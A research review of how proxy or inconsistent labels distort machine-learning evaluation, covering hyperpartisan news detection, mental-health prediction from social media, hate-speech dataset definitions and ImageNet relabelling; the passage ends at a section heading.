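Twenty-eight teams have scores on both test sets, and their ranks on the two are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.04). The organisers listed each team's best submission for each test separately, so a team's two scores may come from different versions of its software. Many teams also concentrated on the articles that people had labelled.

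Most teams used the large dataset in some way. Five trained on it alone and scored between 0.578 and 0.729 on the test labelled by article. Three others tried to clean it first by training a model on the small dataset, running it on the large one and removing every article where the model disagreed with the label. These teams finished 6th, 11th and 16th. The filter removes many wrong labels, but it also removes correctly labelled articles that the small model gets wrong, which are the ones a new model could learn most from. The winners found no way to improve their results with the large dataset and trained only on the 645 articles in the small one.

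Kiesel and colleagues had expected the quantity of data to make up for the labelling errors. It did not, and they suggested that this was because the mislabelled articles are the most informative ones. An even-handed article from a hyperpartisan website could help a model learn to tell partisanship from house style, but the publisher's label marks it as hyperpartisan. They concluded that researchers would do better to label more articles individually. *Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* (2025) follows that advice and leaves out the large dataset because its labels are noisy.

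### How much the gap reveals about the labels

The winning team's two scores differ by 18 points, which is too much to be due to chance. With 628 test articles, chance moves a score by about three points either way, so the top five teams are practically tied.

Suppose that both scores came from the same system, and that it judged 82.2% of the articles in each test set correctly. It matched the publisher's label on 64.3% of articles. By the same reasoning that gave the bounds on a model's accuracy, between 17.9% (0.822 − 0.643) and 53.5% (0.178 + 0.357) of the publisher labels would be wrong. If the system's errors were unrelated to the label errors, the share would be about 28%.

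However, the assumption of equal accuracy is doubtful. The organisers had filtered the small dataset, but not the large one, to remove articles that annotators found hard to judge. The two test sets also came from different collections, and the winners had trained on the small dataset. A system could lose many points for these reasons even if every publisher label were right. The gap is therefore consistent with a large share of wrong labels, but it doesn't measure that share.

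The change in ranking is better evidence of a mismatch. Harder articles would lower everyone's score, but they would not obviously lift Tintin from 27th place to first. Tintin had tuned its system to the publisher labels, and what the system learned was less useful for predicting how people judged articles. *Harvey Mudd College at SemEval-2019 Task 4* (2019) similarly reports that the accuracy of the team's model on validation articles differed heavily depending on the kind of label used to score it.

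### Two kinds of label for the same publishers

Yeh and colleagues came closer to a direct test, because they collected both kinds of label for the same eleven Dutch newspapers. They classed each newspaper as partisan or not by its subscribers' average political position. Three (de Volkskrant, Trouw and Het Parool) leaned left and counted as partisan. Subscribers also rated individual articles, and 766 articles received at least three ratings and a majority verdict.

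| Publisher label | Articles rated | Articles that readers judged partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan (3 newspapers) | 427 | 115 (26.9%) |
| Non-partisan (8 newspapers) | 339 | 86 (25.4%) |

The publisher's label matches the readers' judgment on 368 of the 766 articles, or 48%, and the kappa between them is about 0.01. In this dataset, the label is almost no help in predicting whether readers will find an article partisan. Yeh and colleagues explain that professional editors review the articles and that the newspapers are often partisan only on certain topics.

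This is close to a worst case because even the most left-leaning newspaper scored only −0.64 on a scale from −2 to 2, whereas the SemEval organisers picked publishers that media professionals considered extreme. The readers' judgements are also unreliable, with an alpha of 0.18, and subscribers may not notice a slant they share with their newspaper.

A figure from the United States is much more favourable to labels borrowed from the publisher. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, combined twelve datasets of texts labelled left, centre or right. Most of the news datasets take their labels from AllSides, a website that rates the leaning of American media. Volf and Simko defend this by citing Baly and colleagues, who found that labels for individual articles differed from the outlet's label in only 3.11% of cases. Political leaning may vary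 less within an outlet than partisanship does, since a calm article in a conservative magazine can still be conservative. But if the people rating the articles knew which outlet had published them, that knowledge would also have made the two labels agree more often.

Volf and Simko found a different fault in one of the outlet-labelled datasets, a sample of 100,000 news articles from the web archive CommonCrawl. A classifier that was reliable elsewhere marked about two thirds of the articles as not political. Volf and Simko looked through these and confirmed that most had nothing to do with politics. Such articles have no political leaning, but they were still labelled "left" or "right" according to their outlet. Volf and Simko removed the articles that the classifier was most confident were not political and kept the rest.

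They also tested nine existing models on all twelve datasets. One was trained on 3,200 short statements that GPT-4 had written together with their labels, so the labels came from how the text was produced. Its F1 score was 99% on that dataset, where it may already have seen some of the test statements. On the seven news datasets it scored between 43% and 51%, no better than guessing between left and right. The news articles also differed from the statements in length, style and labeling method, so the labels may not fully explain the lower scores.

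These doubts don't arise when the question is about the publisher. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, have language models assess whole outlets, so an outlet's rating is what they want to predict. *Text and author-level political inference using heterogeneous knowledge representations* (2022) reuses both SemEval datasets but treats them as separate tasks, one about the text and the other about its source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) sorts fifteen outlets into left, centre and right by their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings and keeps only articles with political headlines. Those labels can support a finding about articles from right-leaning outlets, but a finding about right-leaning articles also requires assuming that the articles share their outlet's leaning.

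### Testing online signs of illness on patients

In mental-health research, the direct label is a clinician's diagnosis. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, compared it with three proxies. The illness they studied was schizophrenia, but researchers use the same kinds of proxy for depression. All three came from Twitter:

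- **Affiliation:** 861 users who followed the account of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers.
- **Self-report:** 412 users who had written that they had a diagnosis of schizophrenia.
- **Appraised self-report:** 153 users whose statements two clinicians judged genuine after reading the post along with the ten before and ten after it. The clinicians agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81 between "genuine" and "noisy".

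For each group, Ernala and colleagues chose control users with similar numbers of posts and followers, after excluding anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia. They then recruited 88 patients diagnosed through a structured clinical interview and 55 healthy people. All of them agreed to share their Facebook or Twitter archives.

They trained one model on each proxy group and a fourth on 80% of the clinical group. Each model used the 500 most frequent words and short phrases in its data, plus counts of word categories such as swearing, negative emotion and verbs. They tested each model first on held-out users from its own dataset, then on the clinical group's remaining 20 patients and 9 healthy controls. The table gives accuracy and AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

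| Training data | Accuracy on its own dataset | AUC on its own dataset | Accuracy on clinical test | AUC on clinical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Self-report | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Appraised self-report | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The affiliation model had the best scores on its own data and the worst on the clinical test, where it identified 2 of the 20 patients and classed 5 of the 9 healthy people as ill. All three proxy models were less accurate than answering "patient" every time, which would have been right for 20 of the 29 people, an accuracy of 0.69.

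The words the models relied on help explain why. In the affiliation model, "mental health", "illness" and "stigma" pointed towards schizophrenia, while swear words pointed away from it. People who follow a support organisation include clinicians, carers and campaigners, who discuss the illness a great deal. The patients rarely mentioned it. The affiliation model classed one patient, who swore often, as healthy. The appraised model missed another, whose posts were mostly about travel and hobbies. It had learned how people write when they talk openly about schizophrenia, which many patients do not do online. Excluding every control who mentioned the illness probably made such talk an even stronger indicator.

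Several features of the experiment make the exact scores unreliable. The clinical test had only 29 people, so one person moves accuracy by more than three points. The proxy models were also trained on public Twitter accounts, while 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook, where the patients' accounts were largely private. Some of the drop in scores must be due to the change of platform. Ernala and colleagues argue that language on the two platforms was equivalent, because the average word representations of the patients' Facebook and Twitter posts had a similarity of 0.98. But the same kind of measure also gave 0.98 for the self-report users and the patients, and the self-report model still failed, so a similarity that high evidently does not rule out differences that matter.

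The clinical model had an advantage too, since its training and test data came from the same recruitment. The platform may also have helped it tell the groups apart, because 83% of the patients but only 58% of the healthy controls supplied Facebook data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a high score against a proxy label does not guarantee any success with patients, but weaker evidence of how much of the failure comes from the labels.

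Later researchers have generally accepted the warning. In *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, De Choudhury (2025), who worked on the study, blames over-reliance on proxies and too much eagerness to scale up models. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, add that self-reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with structured interviews, even when researchers ask people directly.

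### Forum labels and the word "anxiety"

In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) still used a collection of Reddit posts labelled by forum, for example r/Anxiety or r/depression. Of the posts from the anxiety forum, 69.3% contained "anxiety", "anxious" or "anxieties". To measure how much models depended on such words, they deleted the names of all four conditions in the dataset from the test posts and ran the models again. The table gives F1 for the anxiety class.

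| Model | Original posts | Names of conditions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MentalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, zero-shot | 0.806 | 0.720 |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.781 | 0.632 |

GPT-5.6-luna rose from fourth place to first, even though it gave no valid label for about 15% of the posts, which Huynh and Pham counted as errors. Qwen fell from third to last. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored highest on the original posts (0.846), but Huynh and Pham did not test it on the altered ones.

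Huynh and Pham suggest that fine-tuning taught Qwen to rely on the names, which a zero-shot model had no opportunity to learn from this dataset. They acknowledge that the models also differed in type and size. Some of the drop may also come from the odd text, since the models were not fine-tuned on posts with words missing. Someone who writes about their anxiety is giving real evidence of it, so the word "anxiety" is not a shortcut cue in the way that an e-mail address is. But an early-warning system is most useful for people who have not yet named their condition, and the original score is a poor guide to how well a model would find them.

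In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Utsa (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Utsa trained a simple classifier to separate posts in anxiety forums from posts in general forums such as r/AskReddit, with no author in both training and test data. Its F1 was 0.893 and fell by less than a point after Utsa masked words such as "anxiety" and "panic". But masking could hardly affect the classifier's inputs, which were not individual words but thirteen measurements, including sentiment, length and the frequency of "I" and "my". The two pronoun measurements alone gave an F1 of 0.870. Anxious people may well write more about themselves, but r/AskReddit consists of questions to other people, so the same measurements would also separate personal stories from questions.

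Utsa also compared the Reddit posts with interviews of 35 people and found that nine of twelve measurements differed between groups in the same direction in both sources. If matching and opposite directions were equally likely, nine or more matches would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and more often when measurements overlap as much as these do. The interviewees had been assessed for depression rather than anxiety. The comparison mildly supports the measurements, but it did not test whether the classifier could identify anyone with an anxiety disorder.

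### A failure that proxy labels did not cause

A fall in performance on a new population does not prove that the training labels were bad. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar, 2026) describes a classifier trained on direct labels, the psychologist's sentence labels from ReDSM5. Its F1 averaged 0.90 across the nine symptoms on Reddit sentences held out of training. The researchers then added a filter meant to remove irrelevant tweets and applied the system to tweets by people who reported having ADHD or autism. Only 9% to 13% of the tweets that this first system flagged contained any language about depressive symptoms.

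The first system failed because its classifier had been trained and tested only on sentences that expressed some symptom. It had learned to tell symptoms apart but not to recognise when a tweet expressed none. The filter was supposed to remove such tweets, but it let almost everything through. After Rizwan and colleagues added a language model to the filtering stage and raised the thresholds, between 48% and 59% of flagged tweets were correct and F1 reached 0.55 to 0.68. These figures come from 150 tweets coded by one researcher, whose initial agreement with a language model's labels was low (kappa 0.28). The same researcher then settled the disagreements, mostly in the language model's favour. The estimates are therefore rough, but the first system's failure is too large to be in doubt.

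### Where proxy labels work as training data

One argument for proxies is that recruiting patients takes time, money and clinical staff, and patients' posts are private. Shani and Stade recommend clinical assessment but accept that many computational projects lack the resources for it.

Borrowed labels can also be defended statistically, because a model trained on enough items can still learn the underlying pattern if most labels are right and the errors are random. The SemEval results partly support this. Two teams that trained only on publisher labels scored 0.725 and 0.729 on articles that people had judged, so those labels did contain information about individual articles. But the winners, using 645 hand-labelled articles, scored nine points higher than those teams did with hundreds of thousands of publisher-labelled ones. More data of the same kind does not help when the errors follow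 a pattern, such as a publisher's style.

Some teams got more from the large dataset by relying less on its labels. One pre-trained its word representations on the dataset's articles and reported higher accuracy on the hand-labelled articles. The team that finished third used the large dataset only to find indicative phrases and trained its classifier on the small one. Checking proxy labels by hand can also help. The appraised self-report model was trained on fewer than half as many users as the self-report model and did better on the clinical test, although its AUC of 0.51 was no better than guessing.

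The defence applies to training but not to testing, where a model scores higher by repeating the proxy's errors. *MENTALBENCH* (2026) avoids proxies by generating 24,750 fictional cases from diagnostic rules that a psychiatrist checked. The labels follow from the rules, but language models wrote the cases, so a model that scores well still has to be tested on how real patients describe themselves.

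Shani and Stade also suggest a less demanding option, which is to compare the proxy with a clinical measure in a subsample. If a proxy is right for 150 of 200 randomly chosen people, its true accuracy probably lies between 69% and 81%. The choice of people matters as much as the number. Interviewing only users who report a diagnosis would show how many of them are ill, but not whether they write like patients who never mention their illness. Even if all 412 self-reporters in Ernala and colleagues' study had schizophrenia, a model trained on their posts could still miss the patient who wrote about travel and hobbies.

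## Hate speech: one label name with several definitions

Annotators read and labeled every post in the main hate-speech datasets. But each research team wrote its own instructions, and the teams gave the resulting classes the same few names: "hate speech", "toxic", "abusive" and "offensive". Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found no common understanding of what such terms mean. The same post can therefore be labeled "toxic" in one dataset but not in another, even if both sets of annotators followed their instructions correctly.

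### Definitions and instructions

Waseem and Hovy (2016) labelled 16,914 tweets as racist, sexist or neither, using a list of eleven criteria that *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) reprints. A tweet counts if it meets any one of them, such as using a sexist or racial slur, negatively stereotyping a minority, or criticising a minority without a well-founded argument.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted to separate hate speech from ordinary swearing. They collected about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a list of hateful words compiled by internet users. At least three crowd workers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The researchers told the workers to consider the context and that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. A tweet quoting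 a rap lyric that contains a sexist slur is therefore sexist by Waseem and Hovy's criteria but not necessarily hate speech by Davidson and colleagues' definition.

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, began with seven labels and ran trials to see which ones crowd workers could tell apart. In one trial, 10 to 20 workers judged each of 88 tweets and disagreed about most of them. Workers chose "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" for many of the same tweets, so the researchers merged the three labels. They tried each name for the merged class, got similar results and kept "abusive". The final dataset has four classes: abusive, hateful, spam and normal.

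The fourth dataset comes from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss their work. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked ten crowd workers per comment whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. They had tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and chosen the one that produced the highest agreement. An extended version of the dataset, associated with Google's Jigsaw unit, labels comments as toxic or normal.

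The table applies these definitions to two posts. The first praises a television series and uses a swear word for emphasis. *Beyond Toxic* (Korotkova and Chung, 2023) takes it from another dataset. The second, "white men are trash", is an example from Khurana and colleagues. The verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions and are not recorded labels.

| Dataset and label | What counts | Praise with a swear word | "White men are trash" |
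|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, "racist" or "sexist" | Slurs, or attacks on a minority, among other criteria | No | No, because the target is not a minority |
| Davidson, "hate speech" | Hatred towards a group, or intent to insult or humiliate its members | No | Yes |
| Davidson, "offensive" | Offensive language that is not hate speech, with no fuller definition in the paper | Open | No, because it is hate speech |
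| Founta, "hateful" | Hatred or insults based on attributes such as race, religion or gender | No | Yes |
| Founta, "abusive" | Strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity, which can show intense emotion | Arguable | Doubtful, because it has no profanity |
| Wikipedia, "attack" | A personal attack or harassment | No | Unclear, because it names no individual |
| Wikipedia, "toxic" | Rude, hateful or disrespectful comments likely to make someone leave a discussion | Probably not | Probably |

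The television post came from a dataset whose annotators marked comments they "personally found toxic". They did not mark this one, but a model that Korotkova and Chung trained on three other datasets did.

### From instructions to labels

Annotators may also depart from the definition they receive. Davidson and colleagues' definition covers insults to any group, but their crowd workers tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful and sexist terms as merely offensive. The label therefore doesn't match its definition within this single dataset, and someone who reads only the definition would expect the "hate speech" class to contain far more sexist tweets.

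The same dataset also contains individual label errors. In one tweet, a user asks why nobody is boycotting a sports team with a racist name. The workers labelled it hate speech. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to skimming, since the tweet contains a slur but the user is arguing against racism. But under Waseem and Hovy's first criterion, the slur alone would be enough for the label, so whether it is an error depends on the definition.

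CrowdFlower, the company that supplied the workers, reported 92% agreement, but most of that agreement must come from the more common classes. A majority of workers labelled 5% of the tweets as hate speech, and the workers were unanimous on 1.3%, or about a quarter of those. The corresponding figures for offensive language are 76% and 53%, so about 70% of those labels were unanimous.

The classifier's scores show the same imbalance. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but its precision on hate speech was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which give an F1 of about 0.51. Even these figures may be too high because, as the paper describes it, the researchers trained the final model on the entire dataset and then had it label the same tweets. The overall score mostly reflects how well the model recognises offensive language and is a poor measure of how well it recognises hate speech, the class that the dataset is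 best known for.

### Testing a model on another team's labels

Fortuna and colleagues (2020) compared the datasets without training a classifier. They represented each class by the average of its word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together (described in Yin and Zubiaga, 2021, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*). The "hate speech" class in Davidson and colleagues' dataset was very different from Waseem and Hovy's racist and sexist classes. It was closer to "identity hate", a narrower label in another version of the Wikipedia data. Fortuna and colleagues concluded that researchers use different definitions for equivalent concepts and that most public datasets are therefore incompatible. But averaged word embeddings also reflect topic, and Waseem and Hovy's dataset has many tweets about women in sport. Such differences in topic could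 separate two classes even if their definitions were identical.

A more direct method is to train a model on one dataset and test it on another. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or normal. They tested it on four classes of harmful tweets and one of normal tweets, counting "toxic" as the correct answer for all four harmful classes. They then removed normal comments about Wikipedia itself, such as those on editing and copyright, from the training data and repeated the test.

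| Test class | Correct after training on all comments | Correct after removing normal comments about Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 94% | 96% |
| Founta, hateful | 62% | 67% |
| Waseem and Hovy, racist | 35% | 40% |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexist | 26% | 30% |
| Founta, normal | 96% | 97% |

The paper's discussion gives 96% for the abusive class, which matches the second version of the experiment. The first version has an overall F1 of 0.90 despite its poor results on racist and sexist tweets, because 72% of the harmful test tweets belong to the abusive class. The overall score does not show that the model missed about three quarters of the sexist tweets.

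### Definition, topic and platform

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko attribute these gaps partly to the definitions, since "toxic" and "abusive" are broad terms and the other three classes are narrower. However, a narrower class should be easy to detect if it falls inside the broader one. Their definition of "toxic" includes hateful and disrespectful comments, so most racist tweets arguably qualify, yet the model missed nearly two thirds of them.

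The effect of platform-specific topics is easier to estimate. Comments about Wikipedia's own affairs made up 58% of the normal training comments, so a model could learn to flag anything unrelated to editing. Removing them improved every result in the table, but only by one to five points, and F1 for Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.89. The platform can't explain the difference between Founta and colleagues' abusive and hateful classes either, because the tweets in both came from the same collection and were labelled by the same pool of workers.

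Explicit language seems to matter more. Among tweets that a topic model assigned to a topic dominated by insults and profanity, the classifier recognised 99% or 100% of each harmful class. It therefore found sexist tweets that used familiar abusive words but missed many that did not. Swear words also caused false positives, as it correctly classified only 26% of the few normal tweets in that topic. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also note that the Wikipedia data contain relatively few examples of hatred towards particular groups. A model can therefore miss tweets that fit its training definition because the training data contain too few similar examples.

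The proportion of toxic to normal comments in the training data also affects which errors a model makes. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained on equal numbers of toxic and normal comments, the model found more of the harmful tweets but misclassified more of the normal ones. Overall F1 hardly changed. Tripling the size of a balanced training set made no difference on average.

Class proportions in a test set can make a model seem to transfer to a new dataset better than it does. Korotkova and Chung merged the hate-speech and offensive classes of Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset into one. A model trained on Wikipedia comments scored an F1 of 0.897 on the test tweets, compared with 0.674 on test comments from Wikipedia. But 2,062 of the 2,478 test tweets were in the merged class, so a program that flagged every tweet would have scored 0.908.

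Yin and Zubiaga collected earlier transfer experiments and found that F1 often fell by around 30 points on a new dataset, although for BERT the fall ranged from 2 to 30. Faulty methods, such as letting information from test items into training, had inflated some of the original scores, which explains part of the fall. Researchers also disagreed about what makes a dataset transfer well. One team credited a high proportion of abusive posts, while another found that two of the datasets with the fewest abusive posts transferred best and credited explicit language and less biased sampling.

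A transfer test can thus show that two labels are not interchangeable, but not why. To isolate the effect of the definitions, researchers would need the same annotators to label the same posts under each one. Founta and colleagues' trial of three label names came close to doing this for names, and it suggests that the choice between "abusive", "offensive" and "aggressive" had little effect on which posts workers put in the merged class.

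### DefVerify: comparing a model with its dataset's definition

Khurana and colleagues tested models against their datasets' definitions of hate speech, using a procedure they call DefVerify. They break a dataset's definition into parts: which groups can be targets, whether these include dominant groups such as men and white people, how a post must refer to the group, and what consequences it might have, such as inciting violence. They mark each part as included, excluded or not mentioned. They then train a model on the dataset and run it on short, simple sentences that each illustrate particular parts. Most of these sentences come from HateCheck, an existing test set of 2,968 sentences, to which they added insults to dominant groups and more sentences that are offensive but not hateful. The correct label for "white men are trash" depends on the definition. They expect an accuracy of at least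 80% on anything the definition clearly includes or excludes. If a model falls short, they search its training data for relevant words.

They applied this to six datasets, fine-tuning two language models on each with five random starting points. Most models failed on parts of their own dataset's definition.

- **Waseem and Hovy:** The models reached an F1 of 0.80 or more on the dataset's own test items but did badly on simple racist and sexist sentences, often calling the racist ones sexist. Only 64 training tweets contained the word "black", and annotators had marked 11 of these as racist.
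- **Davidson and colleagues:** The models recognised incitement to violence but were mediocre on expressions of hatred and insults to groups, which the definition names explicitly. They classed only about half of the merely offensive sentences as offensive.
- **Founta and colleagues:** The models recognised hateful sentences about gender, religion and sexual orientation but also flagged many harmless ones. They classed about 60% of the offensive sentences as abusive.
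- **Dynamically Generated Hate Speech:** Models trained on this dataset, for which people wrote posts to order, did best overall. However, they treated insults to white people as hate speech although the guidelines exclude them. In the training data, 746 posts containing "white" carried the hate label and 394 did not, and many of them expressed white supremacy.

In the last case, a model can learn a shortcut even if every label is correct. The guidelines count praise of white supremacy as hate speech, but a model can learn to associate the label with the word "white" and then apply it to insults that contain the word but that the guidelines exclude.

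However, a failure on DefVerify may occur because annotators ignored the definition, because the dataset contains too few relevant posts, or because the model misclassified test sentences that look nothing like tweets. Searching for keywords can reveal a lack of examples, as it did for "black", but is a weak test of whether the labels are right. Khurana and colleagues also had to rely mostly on the definitions in published papers, because only one of the six datasets had public annotation guidelines. The evidence most strongly supports the practical conclusion that, for most of these datasets, someone who chooses a dataset by its definition cannot expect a model trained on it to behave accordingly.

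Khurana and colleagues also ran the six models on one another's test sets and found that models did not transfer better between datasets with similar definitions. This weakens the view that definitions are the main reason for poor transfer, but the comparison counted only the hate-speech items a model found, not the harmless ones it flagged. The dataset with the best results, Dynamically Generated Hate Speech, was 54% hate speech, so models trained on it may have been more likely to label any text as hate speech. When the researchers retrained on a version with less hate speech, transfer results fell significantly.

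### Does a language model follow the definition or the name?

A zero-shot model needs no labelled posts, so putting the chosen definition in the prompt could avoid these problems, but only if the model follows that definition. It may instead use what it learned in training about the words "hate speech", and then it will give much the same answers under every definition.

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested whether models classify text by the definitions of the classes or by their names. The prompt gave a news text to classify and a whole codebook, the document in which political scientists define each category and give rules for borderline cases. One dataset, on political violence in Pakistan, has twelve classes, including riots and assassinations. The researchers then shuffled the class names but left the definitions in place, so that the definition of an assassination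 might appear under the name "riot". In that case, a model that follows the definitions should answer "riot" when it reads about an assassination, while one that relies on names will answer "assassination" and be wrong. In a milder version, they replaced the names with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1".

The researchers ran both versions on two open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B. Both models did worse with uninformative names and with shuffled ones, so they had been relying partly on the names. Both did well when asked to match a definition, word for word, with its label, so they could find the definitions in the prompt. Both also did poorly when the researchers added a rule that a category did not apply to any text mentioning an elephant.

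Shuffled names are a severe test because the model must use familiar words in ways that contradict their meaning, and even a careful human coder might make mistakes. Uninformative names are a fairer test. A drop in performance with them does not necessarily indicate a fault, because a name can legitimately help when the definition is incomplete, as with "offensive" in Davidson and colleagues' dataset.

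Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistan data from 0.53 to 0.82, but the model may have learned the coders' habits from the labelled examples rather than learned to follow the codebook. The two models were small, and Halterman and Keith expected newer ones to beat their scores quickly. Their results concern political events and shouldn't be used to estimate how today's much stronger models apply a hate-speech policy. The test is easy to repeat on such models, including moderation classifiers that take a written policy as input. A platform could replace "hate speech" with "category A" in its policy and see which decisions change.

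### One rule or many opinions

Annotators may disagree because one of them has made a mistake or because their opinions differ. Röttger and colleagues (2022), whom Khurana and colleagues cite, ask dataset builders to choose between two approaches in advance. In prescriptive annotation, the builders set one rule and annotators apply it, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, and the dataset records how these vary.

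Waseem and Hovy's eleven criteria are close to the prescriptive approach, while asking people what they personally find toxic is descriptive. Many datasets fall between the two. Wulczyn and colleagues asked a short question that left much to the annotators' judgment, and agreement was modest (an alpha of 0.45). That figure suggests the rule was unclear or badly applied if the annotators were all meant to follow the same one, but it reflects ordinary disagreement if they were meant to give their own opinions.

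Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment an attack and a model says it is not. Under a prescriptive approach, the researchers can consult the rule. They may find that the four dissenters misapplied it, so the model is wrong, or that the majority did, so the gold label is wrong. Under a descriptive approach, all ten answers are correct records of opinion, and the model should predict that about 60% of people would see an attack. If the researchers have chosen neither approach and take the majority vote, the model's answer counts as an error, but nobody can tell whether the model broke a rule or agreed with a large minority. The researchers also can't use the earlier bounds on a model's true accuracy, because they would need to know the share of labels that match the concept, and that share is undefined until they define the concept.

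### What a score can mean when people disagree

Many researchers argue that hate speech and toxicity are contested concepts, so no single label can be correct for everyone. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher et al., 2025) notes that scholars disagree about whether hate speech can target any group or only protected minorities. Laws and platform rules differ too. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) points out that a post can be legal, break a platform's rules, and be toxic in one dataset but not in another, without any inconsistency.

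There is good evidence that people label comments differently for reasons other than carelessness. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey of 17,280 people, in which young adults, LGBTQ+ people and those who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A single gold label would hide these differences. Tuning existing classifiers to individual users improved accuracy by 86% on average.

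Berezin and colleagues go further and argue that toxicity is not a property of text. They call a message toxic when an audience perceives it as violating a norm and experiences stress as a result. The same slur can then be an insult from a stranger and a sign of solidarity between friends. This explains why isolated posts are hard to label, but it also means that a hostile message in Chinese is low in toxicity if its recipient cannot read Chinese. Berezin and colleagues accept this, although a moderator may well want to remove the message. Bäumler and colleagues prefer to define hate speech by content and form, since a text often contains no evidence of its author's intention or its effect on readers. Their definition is easier to test but leaves out part of the harm that moderation is supposed to prevent.

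Scores can still be meaningful when annotators disagree. Wulczyn and colleagues trained a model on the share of annotators who called a comment an attack, so a comment flagged by seven of ten had a value of 0.7 instead of a plain "yes". The model's output then estimated that share. For their best type of model, this training raised the rank correlation with the actual shares from 0.59 to 0.68 and slightly improved predictions of the majority verdict. The model predicted other annotators' judgments about as well as the pooled answers of three crowd workers did.

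A score of this kind has a clear meaning only for people like the annotators. Of the workers who labelled Founta and colleagues' English-language tweets, two thirds were men, 48% came from Venezuela, and 9.8% came from the United States. Their opinions may differ from those of the people a tweet insults, so a company that wants to know what its own users find abusive would have to ask some of those users. If it wants to enforce a written rule instead, it needs test posts that trained annotators have checked against that rule.

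Some labels are wrong under any of these definitions. Khurana and colleagues found the sentence "A woman must be obedient" labelled as racism in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. People can disagree about whether the sentence is hate speech, but it isn't about race.

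## ImageNet: wrong labels and whether model rankings survive them

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that became the main test for image classifiers in the 2010s. The version most researchers use comes from a 2012 competition and has 1,000 classes. The test set labels are not public, so researchers usually report accuracy on the 50,000 validation pictures, 50 per class. Several teams have relabelled these pictures and scored the same models against both the old and the new labels. This is the most direct way to find out whether wrong labels change which model scores best, and the studies of 20 Newsgroups did not do it.

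### One label for each picture

ImageNet's builders took the class names from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures of each one. Crowd workers then checked the results. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues later repeated the procedure as closely as they could for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate pictures for one class, with a definition, and selected those that showed the object, regardless of what else was in the scene. A picture's label is therefore the search term that found it, confirmed by people who considered only that term.

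A single label works badly for pictures that contain several objects. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard, a mouse and a desktop computer, all ImageNet classes. The gold label depends on which search found the picture, and a model that names one of the other objects is scored as wrong. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) points out that the labels can be wrong even for a single object. In one example, a school bus has the label "passenger car", which would be reasonable if "school bus" were not also a class. A few classes are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

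Beyer and colleagues used six image models to propose labels for each picture. They kept the original label without further checks where all the models agreed with it. For the other pictures, about half of the total, five people judged each proposal. A model's answer then counted as right if it matched any accepted label. Among the weaker half of the models they tested, an extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with 0.86 of a point on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. Some of the stronger models' progress had come from learning which object ImageNet tends to name. On pictures labelled "desktop computer", naming one of the visible objects at random would match the label 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. A model might exceed 30% by choosing the most prominent object, but the best models beat random choice across 253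 ambiguous classes.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough relabelling so far. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the prominent objects in each picture and revised the class definitions as they went. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of pictures that show no ImageNet class. A third of the pictures contain objects from more than one class.

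### How confident learning finds suspect labels

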